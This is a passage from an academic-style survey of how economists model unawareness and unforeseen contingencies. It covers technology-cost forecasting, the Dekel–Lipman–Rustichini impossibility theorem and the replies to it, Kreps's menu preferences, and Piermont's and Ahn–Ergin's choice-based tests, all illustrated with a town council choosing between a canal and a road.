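| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.62 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.42 |

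Ten years ahead, the price could easily be double or half the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

Popper would not have accepted such a trend as a basis for prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a trend, unlike a scientific law, can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He thought that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, and that neither is true of human society. Farmer and Lafond have a good reply. They can use a trend that isn't a law if they know how often and how badly extending it has failed. Several trends in their data did break, and their measured errors include the effects of those breaks.

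However, the measured errors probably understate those that someone choosing among young technologies would face. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost had fallen, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Nuclear electricity was one of the thirteen technologies they dropped, because its cost had risen. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

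Knowing how much of a product will be made does not seem to remove the surprises in its cost. *Wright's law* relates a product's cost to the total quantity made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares forecasts based on this law with forecasts that extend the cost trend. The errors of the two methods are highly correlated, even though the forecasts based on Wright's law used the true figures for later production.

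These methods assign probabilities to the future cost of items already on the list, but they cannot add new ones. The price record for solar modules goes back to 1956, when a watt of capacity cost $256, and before the product existed there was no trend to extend. The council could have studied how the cost of moving goods had fallen across all existing means of transport to help judge how likely a cheaper rival was, but it could not have looked up the cost of rail carriage without first thinking of railways.

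### Three kinds of discovery

How much an agent can list in advance also depends on which part of the decision problem a discovery changes. Karni and Vierø distinguish discoveries of new consequences, new acts and new links between acts and consequences.

One of their examples of a new consequence is syphilis, which they say came to Europe after the voyages to the Americas, though historians dispute its origin. Europeans already knew that sex could transmit disease, so a cautious person could have listed "some venereal disease that nobody here has seen". But nobody could have said how bad the disease would be, and the utility of that entry depends on its severity.

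The nuclear chain reaction and option trading are examples of new acts. People knew about explosions and electricity long before physicists found this way to produce them, and about financial gains and losses long before anyone traded options. A vague description of a new act is less useful for performing it than for preparing against it. A government that lists "somebody builds an atomic bomb" can move its arsenals, but it can't choose to build a bomb until it knows roughly how. Likewise, an investor can worry about a fall in prices without having thought of options, but can't buy protection in a form that nobody has devised.

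Karni and Vierø illustrate the discovery of a new link with the French hospitals in Panama during France's attempt to dig the canal. Doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but not the link between them. If we build states from acts and consequences, as Karni does, one state is "patients catch the fever with the bowls and escape it without them". The list includes this state without mentioning mosquitoes, and Karni and Vierø treat it as one that the doctors believed impossible. The discovery raises the state's probability above zero without changing the list.

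This fits their other example better, because Newton's mechanics implied that light from a moving torch should travel faster than light from a stationary one, so a physicist who trusted Newton had a reason to rule out equal speeds. The French doctors may never have asked whether the bowls could spread fever. If they hadn't, the theorist's list included a state that the doctors were unaware of in the ordinary sense. Still, new links are the easiest of the three to list in advance, because an agent can go through every pairing of a known act with a known consequence and ask whether anything rules it out.

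The railway could add a new way for a canal to fail, a worse debt than any on the list, or the option of building a line, depending on what the council has already written down. The council might have guarded against a failed canal by asking what could leave one idle even while trade grew, but that question would not have given it the option of building a railway.

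## Modelling unawareness: an impossibility theorem and the models that answer it

Anyone writing about the council today knows about railways and can put them in a state space. It is harder to express, within that state space, that the council has never thought of them. From the late 1980s several economists tried to do this by adapting their existing models of ignorance. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) argued, with a proof a few lines long, that no such adaptation could work.

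### Knowledge as an operator

Economists usually model knowledge by listing, for each state in a state space *S*, the states that the agent could not rule out if that state were the true one. The agent knows an event in a given state if the event is true in every state on that state's list. K(*E*) is the set of states in which the agent knows the event *E*. Since K(*E*) is a set of states, it is also an event, and the agent may or may not know it. ¬*E* is the event that *E* is false, so ¬K(*E*) is the event that the agent does not know *E*, and K¬K(*E*) is the event that the agent knows that it does not know *E*.

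In the usual version of the model, the lists divide the state space into separate groups, and the agent knows only which group contains the true state. Such an agent has *negative introspection*, which means that whenever it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. This describes the council's ignorance about trade but not its failure to think of railways. Dekel and colleagues borrow an example from Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway. If the regulations never crossed his mind, it would be absurd to say he knew that he didn't know about them.

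An obvious remedy is to let the lists overlap, which allows negative introspection to fail. Dekel and colleagues test this on a variation of a Sherlock Holmes story. A house has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. One night neither animal makes a sound. Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, but Watson concludes nothing.

| True state | What Watson hears | States Watson cannot rule out |
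|---|---|---|
| *a*: a man breaks in | The dog barks | *a* |
| *b*: a dog breaks in | The cat howls | *b* |
| *c*: nobody breaks in | Nothing | *a*, *b*, *c* |

State *a* is the only state in which Watson knows that a man broke in. In *b* he knows that he doesn't know this, because he has inferred from the cat's howl that the intruder was a dog. In *c* he doesn't know that a man broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. This remains true however many layers of "doesn't know that he doesn't know" we add, so in *c* Watson seems to be unaware of the human intruder.

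The model runs into trouble when we ask whether Watson is aware of his own unawareness. If we count him as unaware of an event when he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on, then "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is true only in *c*. Watson never knows that *c* is the true state, because when it is, he can't rule out the others. "Watson does not know that *c* is true" therefore holds in every state, and in this model he knows whatever holds in every state. Since he knows that he doesn't know *c* is true, he counts as aware of *c*. So in *c* he is unaware of the human intruder but aware of that unawareness, which Dekel and colleagues find completely unreasonable.

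### The theorem

Dekel and colleagues leave unawareness undefined, to rule out the possibility that a better definition would avoid this problem. They let U(*E*), the set of states in which the agent is unaware of *E*, be anything that meets three conditions, and they add a fourth condition on knowledge. *A* ⊆ *B* means that event *B* is true wherever event *A* is, and ∅ is the event that is never true.

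| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An agent unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that it does not know *E* | U(*E*) ⊆ ¬K(*E*) ∩ ¬K¬K(*E*) |
| KU introspection | An agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event *E* | KU(*E*) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | An agent unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E* | U(*E*) ⊆ UU(*E*) |
| Necessitation | An agent always knows what is true in every state | K(*S*) = *S* |

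The theorem is that an agent who meets all four conditions is never unaware of anything:

U(*E*) ⊆ UU(*E*) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(*E*) = ¬K(*S*) = ∅

To follow the steps, let *E* be the arrival of a railway, and suppose that in some state the council is unaware of it.

1. By AU introspection, the council is unaware of being unaware of the railway.
2. Plausibility applies to any event, including this unawareness. So the council does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of the railway.
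3. By KU introspection, the council never knows that it is unaware of the railway. "The council does not know that it is unaware of the railway" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the same event as *S*.
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, the council does not know *S*. By necessitation it always knows *S*, so there can be no state in which the council is unaware of the railway.

If we replace necessitation with *monotonicity*, the condition that an agent who knows *E* also knows everything *E* implies, then an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Any model built from lists of states satisfies both necessitation and monotonicity, whether or not the lists overlap, so no model like Watson's can meet the three conditions on unawareness.

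A theorist could give up the lists and choose K directly. Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example of this kind in which the agent is unaware of some events and knows others. It has an odd feature, though. In state *c* the agent knows "*a* or *c*" but does not know "*a*, *b* or *c*", which follows from it. They exclude the example with a condition called *weak necessitation*, that someone aware of a possibility knows the obvious truths about it. A councillor who had thought of railways would surely know that a railway will either come or not come. In symbols:

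¬U(*E*) ⊆ K(*S*)

Their second result is that, under the three conditions and weak necessitation, an agent who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. The first part of the chain above gives U(*E*) ⊆ ¬K(*S*) without using necessitation, so an agent who is unaware of *E* does not know *S*. By weak necessitation, that agent is therefore unaware of every event *F*, and by plausibility the agent knows none of them.

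The result covers "standard" models, which Dekel and colleagues define by two assumptions. *Real states* means that in each state every statement is either true or false, and obvious tautologies are always true. *Event sufficiency* means that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, an agent who knows one knows the other, and an agent who is aware of one is aware of the other. "A railway will come or it will not" and "it will rain or it will not" are both true in every state, so under event sufficiency a council that knows the one about rain also knows the one about railways.

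They trace the problem to treating each state as both the theorist's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the council is unaware of railways, its own descriptions should leave them out, and "a railway will come" should be neither true nor false in the states it considers. So they suggest dropping the assumption of real states. They include a small example of how to do this, but only to show where their theorem stops applying.

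### Must the conditions hold in every state?

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) accepts the proof but denies that it supports the 1998 paper's title. The proof requires the three conditions to hold in every state of the model, but some states are there only to represent what an agent cannot rule out. For example, a theorist studying rational players who suspect each other of being irrational has to include states in which the players are irrational, without predicting that any of them will be. Fritz and Lederman would impose the conditions only in states that describe situations the theorist wants to make predictions about.

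They also argue that the conditions *cannot* hold in every state. Suppose they hold in the true state, and the council there is unaware of the railway. By steps 1 and 2 of the proof, the council does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of the railway. The normal way to represent someone not knowing something is to include, among the states they can't rule out, one in which it is false. Here that would be a state in which the council *does* know that it is unaware of the railway, which violates KU introspection.

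One of Fritz and Lederman's models has four states. In state 1 the agent cannot rule out any of the four, and can distinguish state 1 from the rest but cannot distinguish states 2, 3 and 4 from one another. The agent is therefore unaware of the event that state 2 is true, and all three conditions hold in state 1. In state 3 the agent is unaware of the same event and knows that they are unaware of it. Fritz and Lederman say state 3 needs no interpretation beyond its part in describing what the agent knows in state 1. Dekel and colleagues can hardly object to strange states as such, since their own remedy uses states in which "a railway will come or it will not" isn't true.

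This reply seems right about the 1998 proof, but Fritz and Lederman found another proof that needs its conditions to hold only in the true state. Suppose someone aware of "*E* and *F*" must be aware of *E* and of *F*, and someone aware of "not *E*" must be aware of *E*. Now suppose an agent is aware of some event *E*. *E* is the same set of states as "*E* and *S*", so the agent is aware of *S*. *S* is the negation of ∅, so the agent is aware of ∅. For any event *F*, ∅ is the same set as "∅ and *F*", so the agent is aware of every event.

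They avoid the impossibility result by rejecting the condition about "and". Neither "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" nor "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" is true in any state, so in a state-space model they are the same event. A shepherd who has never heard of black holes can conceive of that event by thinking about sheep. The condition looks obvious only if we imagine the agent reading a sentence with two parts, but an event is a set of states and doesn't have those parts.

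Whether the conditions are reasonable also depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman separate three meanings:

- *Attending*: in the original Holmes story, Inspector Gregory did not attend to the dog's silence until Holmes mentioned it, though he understood at once.
- *Conceiving*: a person who has never encountered computers cannot form the thought that computer prices are falling.
- *Processing*: someone may have every concept in a very long and complicated sentence and still be unable to work out whether it is true.

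Watson belongs with Gregory, because he knows what a barking dog is. The council is more like the person who has never encountered computers. Plausibility fits the council much better. We all know that there are more than four stars, but hardly anyone was attending to that a moment ago, so if awareness means attention, knowing something does not require being aware of it.

### Weakening plausibility

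Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects to plausibility even when awareness means conceiving. The objection is to its second half, which says that an agent unaware of *E* does not know that it does not know *E*. By KU introspection, the council can never know that it is unaware of the railway, so "the council does not know that it is unaware of the railway" is true in every state. As a set of states, this is the same event as "it will rain or it will not", which the council knows because it can think about rain. Plausibility then implies that the council, by knowing this about rain, is aware of its own unawareness of the railway. Holliday compares this to arguing that a student who is aware of one number must be aware of every number from which it can be calculated.

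Holliday therefore keeps the second half of plausibility only where "the agent does not know *E*" is false in at least one state, and leaves the other conditions unchanged. This blocks the second step of the proof, and Holliday gives models in which all the conditions hold and agents are unaware of some events. The simplest is a new version of Watson's story with three *partial* states. One leaves open whether the dog barks, one says that it does, and one says that it doesn't. If the dog barks, Watson is aware of all three. If it is silent, he is aware only of the state that leaves the matter open, so he doesn't distinguish barking from silence or, as AU introspection requires, being aware of the barking from being unaware of it.

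*Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) also defends models in which the content of a thought is just a set of possible worlds. Elliott describes two mental maps of Australia that look the same, except that the key to one has a symbol for kangaroos. Where the map with that key has no symbol, it represents that there are no kangaroos. A blank on the other map represents nothing about kangaroos, so its owner could not reach a conclusion about them by reasoning from it.

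Elliott thinks the condition to give up depends on whether we are modelling knowledge or belief. For knowledge, KU introspection holds because nobody can know a falsehood, so we must give up plausibility, for roughly Holliday's reason. For belief, Elliott would give up KU introspection, because people can be wrong about their own minds. For example, someone persuaded by a theory that nobody is ever really "aware of" any proposition might believe they are unaware of a proposition even while thinking about it.

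Elliott then tries to prove, with an example of three worlds, that belief can satisfy the remaining conditions without making unawareness impossible, but the example fails. The agent, Iggy, is unaware of the event that the second world is the true one, and there is no world in which he believes it. "Iggy does not believe it" is therefore true in every world, and Iggy believes whatever is true in every world. So he believes that he does not believe something he is unaware of, which plausibility forbids.

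Holliday argues that models of rational belief generally have this problem, because some events are impossible to believe. An example is "a nuclear weapon will end the war, but we do not believe that a nuclear weapon will end the war". No reasonable person could believe both halves at once, and many people in 1939 were unaware of the idea. So weakening plausibility looks like the better remedy for belief as well as knowledge.

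Elliott's broader conclusion doesn't depend on the faulty example. Anyone who treats contents as sets of worlds has already accepted that a person who knows one tautology knows them all, including tautologies about railways. Elliott thinks the 1998 theorem is this familiar oddity in a new form. That seems fair, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who already found the oddity unacceptable.

### One firm, two blind spots

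Other theorists accepted the theorem and built richer models. Schipper compares several of them on a single example. A firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower the value by $20, but doesn't know whether it will happen. A potential buyer has thought of a possible innovation that would raise the value by $20, and is also unsure whether it will happen. The owner knows that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner hasn't thought of the innovation.

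Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, the computer scientists who published the first formal model of awareness, would start with four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation. Neither person can rule out any of the four. In each state the theorist also gives each person an *awareness set*, a list of sentences. The owner's set contains every sentence built from "there is a lawsuit", including "the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit". The buyer's set contains every sentence built from "there is an innovation".

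A person *implicitly* knows any sentence that is true in every state they can't rule out. They *explicitly* know the sentence if it is also in their awareness set. The owner implicitly knows "the owner is unaware of the innovation", which is true in all four states, but does not explicitly know it, because the sentence mentions the innovation. Event sufficiency fails in this model, because the owner explicitly knows "there is a lawsuit or there is not" but not "there is an innovation or there is not", even though both are true in the same four states.

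Awareness sets are very flexible, since the theorist can put any sentences in them. Schipper objects to implicit knowledge because it would let Isaac Newton say that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Some theorists reply that implicit knowledge is what a person would know if they became aware of the matter. Schipper answers that whatever made them aware might also change their information. Another problem is practical, since nobody could show the buyer this model without revealing the lawsuit.

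*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces instead of one. It arranges the spaces in a *lattice*, an order from poorer to richer vocabularies in which any two spaces have a richest space below both and a poorest space above both. The firm needs four spaces, with nine states in all. The values in the table are based on the assumption that the two effects are additive.

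| What the space can describe | States | Value per share | Whose view it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | 4 | $80, $100, $100 or $120 | The theorist's |
| Lawsuit only | 2 | $80 or $100 | The owner's |
| Innovation only | 2 | $100 or $120 | The buyer's |
| Neither | 1 | $100 | The buyer's as the owner imagines it, and the owner's as the buyer imagines it |

Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, which we find by deleting whatever the poorer space's vocabulary can't express. Whichever of the four full states is true, the owner considers possible only the two states in the lawsuit space. In both of those states, the owner believes that the buyer considers only the single state in the poorest space.

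An event now has to cover several spaces. "There is a lawsuit" consists of one state in the lawsuit space and two in the full space, and "there is no lawsuit" consists of three others. The remaining three states, including both states the buyer considers, belong to neither event. The model represents the buyer's unawareness of the lawsuit this way, which means giving up real states.

In the lawsuit example, the 1998 proof fails at its third step, which relies on a single event *S* that is trivially true and that everyone knows. In the lattice, each vocabulary has its own trivial truth. Here *S* is replaced by "there is a lawsuit or there is not", which is true in only six of the nine states. The buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, so the buyer doesn't know that this statement is true. The chain therefore leads back to U(*E*) instead of ending in ∅, and proves nothing.

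Heifetz and colleagues keep most of what economists usually assume about knowledge. Their agents never know anything false, always know what they know, and, when they are aware of something they don't know, know that they don't know it. Holliday thinks the model gives up too much to achieve this, in two respects. First, "or" stops behaving normally. In the lawsuit space, "there is a lawsuit" can be true while "there is a lawsuit or an innovation" is neither true nor false, because the space has no word for innovations.

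Holliday also objects to defining unawareness of an event as not knowing it and not knowing that one doesn't know it. Suppose an investor is sure that a firm is profitable when it is actually hiding losses. The investor doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't. They also don't know that they don't know it, because they think they do. The definition therefore counts the investor as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though they are thinking about it. This is a serious limitation for a theory of decisions, because people who overlook possibilities are often overconfident too.

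Jing Li's model describes states by their answers to yes-or-no questions, which in the firm example are "Is there a lawsuit?" and "Is there an innovation?" The full state space contains every combination of answers, and deleting the questions a person has not thought of gives that person's own space. The buyer's space has two states. The buyer imagines an owner who has thought of neither question and whose space therefore has a single state. Li's published model covers one person, and an unpublished extension covers several. In the firm example, the model gives the same spaces as the lattice. Li adds a method for building each person's space from a list of questions, with awareness specified separately from information.

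### Would they trade?

Economists call a trade *speculative* if the two sides make it purely because they have different information or awareness. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that speculative trade cannot happen under strong assumptions: the traders start from the same probabilities, are never certain of anything false, know what they know, and have common knowledge that everyone is rational. If a buyer offered $100 a share, an owner who met these assumptions would take the offer as a sign of good news and keep the shares. Heifetz and colleagues contrast the result with currency markets, where most of the enormous daily trade is purely speculative.

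They conclude that speculative trade is compatible with these strong assumptions about knowledge and rationality once people can be unaware of things. In the case of the firm, suppose the owner gives the lawsuit a probability of one half and the buyer gives the innovation the same probability. A share is then worth $90 to the owner and $110 to the buyer, so at a price of $100 each expects to gain $10. The offer doesn't make the owner suspicious, because the owner thinks the buyer values a share at exactly $100. If both probabilities are correct, the true expected value is also $100, and neither gains anything on average.

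The price matters in this example because an offer of $101 would puzzle the owner, who can think of no reason for a rational buyer to pay more than $100. The owner might suspect that the buyer had thought of something new, but the owner's two states cannot represent that suspicion.

Fritz and Lederman obtain speculative trade within a single state space. Alice and Bob consider five equally likely states and choose between a sure payment of 4 and a gamble. Bob never learns anything about the state. Alice's information is as follows:

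| State | The gamble pays | States Alice cannot rule out | Average payment over those states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.33 |

Alice prefers the gamble in every state. Bob expects it to pay (1 + 5 + 7 + 5 + 1)/5 = 3.8 and prefers the sure 4. He learns nothing from Alice's eagerness, because she would be just as eager in any other state. By taking the gamble, she gives up 0.2 on average over the five states. She makes the same mistake as Watson, because in state 1 she fails to reason that in state 2 or 3 she would have known exactly where she was. The owner and the buyer, by contrast, reason correctly about everything they have thought of, so the firm is a closer parallel to the council than Alice's gamble is.

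### From describing the agent to advising it

A theorist can use the lattice to predict that the owner will sell at $100, but the owner can't use the whole lattice to decide whether to sell. Schipper points out that the lattice contains a smaller model for each person, made up only of spaces that person can understand. The owner's model consists of the lawsuit space and the one-state space below it. In that model a share is worth $90, so selling at $100 is the right choice even if the innovation is in fact certain.

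The same is true of the canal example. If the full space includes the railway, the theorist can calculate how likely the railway must be for the road to be the better choice. In the council's own space, which has no railway, the canal is still the better choice. Fritz and Lederman suggest attaching probabilities only to the events that an agent is attending to, which would leave the council with its original table.

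Dekel and colleagues wrote that their suggested remedy would be useful only if it could support an interesting theory of decisions, and they left open whether it could. The later models describe much more precisely what the council is missing. But to give the council different advice, a theory would have to let it consider possibilities that its own states cannot describe.

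## What choices reveal about contingencies a person cannot name

The economist David Kreps started with a person's choices instead of a description of the possibilities they had considered. Someone who expects surprises will pay to delay a decision, even if they cannot say what the surprises might be. An observer can then ask what view of the future would explain the payment.

### Paying to keep options open

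Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between *menus*, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later. Suppose the council doesn't have to commit in 1820. It can sign the canal loan, which leaves it with the menu {canal}, or spend the money on the road, which leaves {road}. It can also pay a landowner to keep the canal route free until 1825, which leaves {canal, road}.

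If the council knew which project it would prefer in 1825, it would value the menu {canal, road} no more than the better of {canal} and {road}. A council that strictly prefers the larger menu to each of the smaller ones must therefore be unsure what it will want.

Kreps put three conditions on a person's preferences between menus:

1. The person can rank any two menus, and the rankings never run in a circle.
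2. Adding an option never makes a menu worse.
3. If adding an option to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a larger menu that contains the first one brings no benefit either.

For example, a council with the canal and the road on its menu might see no use in adding the option to deepen the river. Under the third condition, it would still see no use in that option if the menu also included a new bridge.

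Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions, with a finite set of options, ranks menus as if by the formula:

V(*A*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> max<sub>*x* in *A*</sub> *u*(*x*, *s*)

Here *A* is a menu, *s* is a *subjective state*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is how much the person would value option *x* in that state. The person expects to learn the state and then pick the best option on the menu. The menu's value is the total, over all the subjective states, of what the best option is worth. Suppose the council has two subjective states:

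| Option | Subjective state 1 | Subjective state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Canal | 10 | −6 |
| Road | 2 | 2 |

The three menus then have these values:

- {canal}: 10 − 6 = 4
- {road}: 2 + 2 = 4
- {canal, road}: 10 + 2 = 12

Neither project is better than the other if the council has to commit itself now, but keeping both open adds 8.

Savage's theory takes the states as given, whereas Kreps derives them from preferences. A subjective state is a way the person might come to value the options. In state 2 the council prefers the road, whether because trade has stagnated, because a railway has opened or for some reason nobody has imagined. Kreps (1992) reinterpreted the model this way in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*. The old councillor, who expects some new way of moving goods but has no idea what, could have preferences that fit the table.

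But the old councillor can't use the theorem to work out how much to pay the landowner. The theorem assumes that the council can already rank the menus, and derives the states from that ranking. It doesn't help a councillor who doesn't know whether to write −6 or −60 for the canal in state 2. It also gives a council that expects no surprises no reason to start expecting them.

### Finding a single list of subjective states

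The same preferences can fit quite different subjective states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with a person who always prefers a longer menu and is indifferent between menus of the same length. Suppose the council feels this way about the canal, the road and deepening the river. Either of these lists would explain its preferences:

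| Option | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| River | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With list A, menus of one, two and three options are worth 1, 2 and 3. With list B they are worth 3, 5 and 6, so the ranking is the same. But the lists have no state in common, since every state in A has a tie for second place and no state in B has any ties. If an observer can't tell which list is right, it is hard to say the preferences reveal what the council has in mind.

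Dekel and colleagues, the economists who had proved the impossibility theorem about unawareness, solved this by adding lotteries to the menus. Suppose the council's menu contains the canal and a coin toss between the road and the river, and someone offers to add a coin toss between the canal and the river. If the council has list A, the addition is worthless, because in every state one of the existing options is at least as good. If it has list B, the addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because the new toss is the best option in state B3. The council's reaction to the offer therefore rules out at least one of the lists.

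Their main condition is that being able to toss a coin between options on a menu makes the person neither better nor worse off. This is reasonable for someone who will maximize expected utility when choosing from the menu, because a toss is worth the average of the two options and so can't beat the better one. If the person also ranks menus consistently and without sudden jumps, and isn't indifferent between all of them, the subjective state space is essentially unique. The proof assumes that the person will maximize expected utility in every subjective state.

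Dekel and colleagues did not need Kreps's second condition. Their theorem allows for a council that prefers {road} to {canal, road} because it expects its successors to be tempted by a grand but useless canal. They could also compare two councils' subjective state spaces. If extra options matter to the first council whenever they matter to the second, the first council's space contains all of the second's states. This comparison means little in Kreps's original model, where the same preferences can fit both a short list of states and a longer list that includes it.

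Even with lotteries, menu choices do not reveal how probable the person thinks each state is. In the two-state canal example, suppose the states are equally likely, so that the menus have average values of 2, 2 and 6. The averages would be the same if state 1 had a probability of one quarter and utilities twice as large, and state 2 had a probability of three quarters and utilities a third smaller. An observer therefore can't infer from the council's payment to the landowner how likely the council thinks the canal is to fail.

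Dekel and colleagues suggest a way around this problem for a person who knows how much they will value money whatever else happens, since money then provides the same scale in every state. Another approach combines subjective states with ordinary ones. Nehring (1999) studied acts that assign a menu to each listed state, such as "keep both projects open if trade grows, and only the road if it doesn't". *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) uses a similar structure to separate beliefs about a person's future tastes from the strength of those tastes.

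### Does the person foresee the subjective states?

The canal example uses the utilities the council wrote down at the start, when its only states were growing and stagnating trade. A council that has thought only about trade, and trusts its list completely, could rank the menus exactly as the old councillor does. Paying the landowner is therefore not evidence that the council expects something it can't name.

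Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, proves that any preferences that meet Kreps's conditions could belong to someone who is aware of every option and is unsure only about which one they will prefer.

Dekel and colleagues had raised the problem themselves. If the agent foresees every payoff the options might bring, they ask, "do we really have unforeseen contingencies?" They leave the question open. The agent may really think in terms of future payoffs, in which case arguably nothing that matters is unforeseen. Or the agent may be unable to imagine what might happen and only behave *as if* they had a list of payoffs.

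Dekel and colleagues argue that the theorem is useful even to someone who thinks that subjective states leave out part of what it is like to face the unforeseen. They compare it to Savage's theorem. Once Savage had stated the sure-thing principle, Ellsberg could look for sensible choices that violated it. Likewise, someone who doubts subjective states should look for a sensible choice that the menu conditions rule out. Dekel and colleagues thought the most promising place to look was the assumption that people know all their available actions.

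The railway example shows why this assumption matters. A subjective state specifies what the canal and the road would be worth, so it can represent a railway that ruins the canal. It can't represent a railway that the town might want to build, because no menu the council can consider includes one. The formula therefore counts only the first effect, although both are reasons to wait.

### Refusing every plan

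Piermont's own test is about options the person has not heard of. In his example, Hal's mother will buy him a new phone in six months, but she wants his instructions today. If Hal knows all the phones and is unsure only about their prices, he can write a *contingent plan*, a list of which phone to buy at each set of prices. The plan works as well as waiting would, so he has no reason to pay for a delay. But if Hal suspects there is a phone he has never heard of and might prefer, he can't be sure that any plan he writes will get him the best one.

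The council could write "dig the canal if trade has grown by 1825, and otherwise improve the road". If trade is the council's only worry, it should be willing to commit to this plan. The old councillor would want to add an instruction for the case where something better than both has appeared. Piermont's plans can include that condition, but they must also name an option to choose when it is met, and the councillor has no name for a railway.

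A plan is *acceptable*, in Piermont's terms, if the person is sure that the option it prescribes will be available and that they won't by then know of one they prefer. Piermont proves two results for models with finitely many states:

- Someone who is aware of every option always has an acceptable plan.
- Someone who finds every plan unacceptable knows that they may be unaware of something.

A person who would rather pay for a delay than commit to any plan must be aware that they may be unaware of something, which Piermont calls *introspective unawareness*. The suspicion alone can be enough to make someone delay. A council might refuse every plan because it thinks a better option may turn up, even if none ever does.

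Testing whether someone is unaware of a contingency can make them aware of it, as with the clause in Schipper's contracts. Piermont objects on similar grounds to several choice-based definitions, including one by the economist Asen Kochov that relies on hedges against an event. In Piermont's method, the council writes its own plan and names the smallest payment it would accept to be bound by it. The experimenter then draws a random amount of money. If the amount is at least what the council asked for, the council receives it and must follow the plan. Otherwise, the council gets nothing and stays free to choose in 1825.

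Suppose the council asks for £50. If the draw is £80, it receives £80 and is bound, but if the draw is £30, it stays free. Exaggerating would not raise the payment and could only make the council miss a deal it would have liked. A council that is happy with its plan should ask for nothing. The experimenter never mentions railways and doesn't need to know about them.

A person may refuse a plan for other reasons. Piermont points out that the conditions in a plan depend on what the person will know, which they might not be able to prove to a court. A council may also prefer to wait if it doubts that anyone would enforce its plan properly, or if a long plan would take too much effort to write.

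The test also seems to miss some of what the council fails to foresee. Piermont's plans can refer to the person's own future preferences, so the council could write "dig if by then we prefer the canal to the road". If a railway would only make the canal a bad investment, this plan covers that case even if nobody has imagined a railway. Refusing every plan reveals that the council suspects it is missing an option, but its choices may not reveal that it has failed to foresee a cause of failure.

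The test also cannot detect someone who is unaware and doesn't suspect it, like most of the council in 1820. Such a person would commit to a plan as readily as someone who had thought of everything. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) show how to identify some of these people by comparing the menus they choose with what they later choose from them. If councils regularly pay nothing to keep the road available but sometimes pick it when they can, they had overlooked a subjective state. But the comparison needs a record of repeated choices, and the town will decide about its canal only once.

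### Changing the description

Another way to detect an overlooked possibility is to mention it and see whether the person's choices change. Dekel and colleagues use this idea in their survey *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (1998) to distinguish unforeseen events from events with probability zero. Telling someone that an event "might or might not happen" gives them no information about whether it will, but can change their decision if they had not thought of the event.

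Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, built a model of choice around this effect. In one of their examples, a health insurance policy has a $500 deductible for surgery. A second policy lists a $500 deductible for laminotomy, an operation on the spine, and a $500 deductible for all other surgery. The two provide the same cover, but a customer who had not thought of laminotomies might pay more for the second.

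In the model, the person gives each event a weight, and the probability of an event is its weight divided by the total weight of all the events on the list:

P(*E*) = *ν*(*E*) / (sum of *ν* over the listed events)

The weight of an event need not equal the combined weight of its parts. Suppose the council reads a report with two entries, "the canal is busy" and "the canal stands idle", and gives them weights of 6 and 4. The probability of a busy canal is 0.6, and digging has its original expected utility of 3.6. Now suppose the report divides the second entry into "idle because trade stagnates", with a weight of 4, and "idle for some other reason", with a weight of 3. The probability of a busy canal falls to 6/13, or about 0.46, and the expected utility of digging becomes:

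(6 × 10 + 7 × (−6)) / 13 ≈ 1.4

The road is still worth 2, so the council changes its mind, even though the new report contains no new facts and does not mention railways. The other reasons added nothing to the weight of "the canal stands idle" until the report mentioned them. In the published version of their paper, Ahn and Ergin call such events *completely overlooked*, and they call an event *transparent* if mentioning it makes no difference.

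The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert made a mistake that fits the model. He thought the probability of getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin was 2/3, because he treated three cases as equally likely: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. The first case consists of two, heads then heads and heads then tails. If someone had offered d'Alembert a bet on heads then tails, he might have listed all four cases and reached the correct answer of 3/4.

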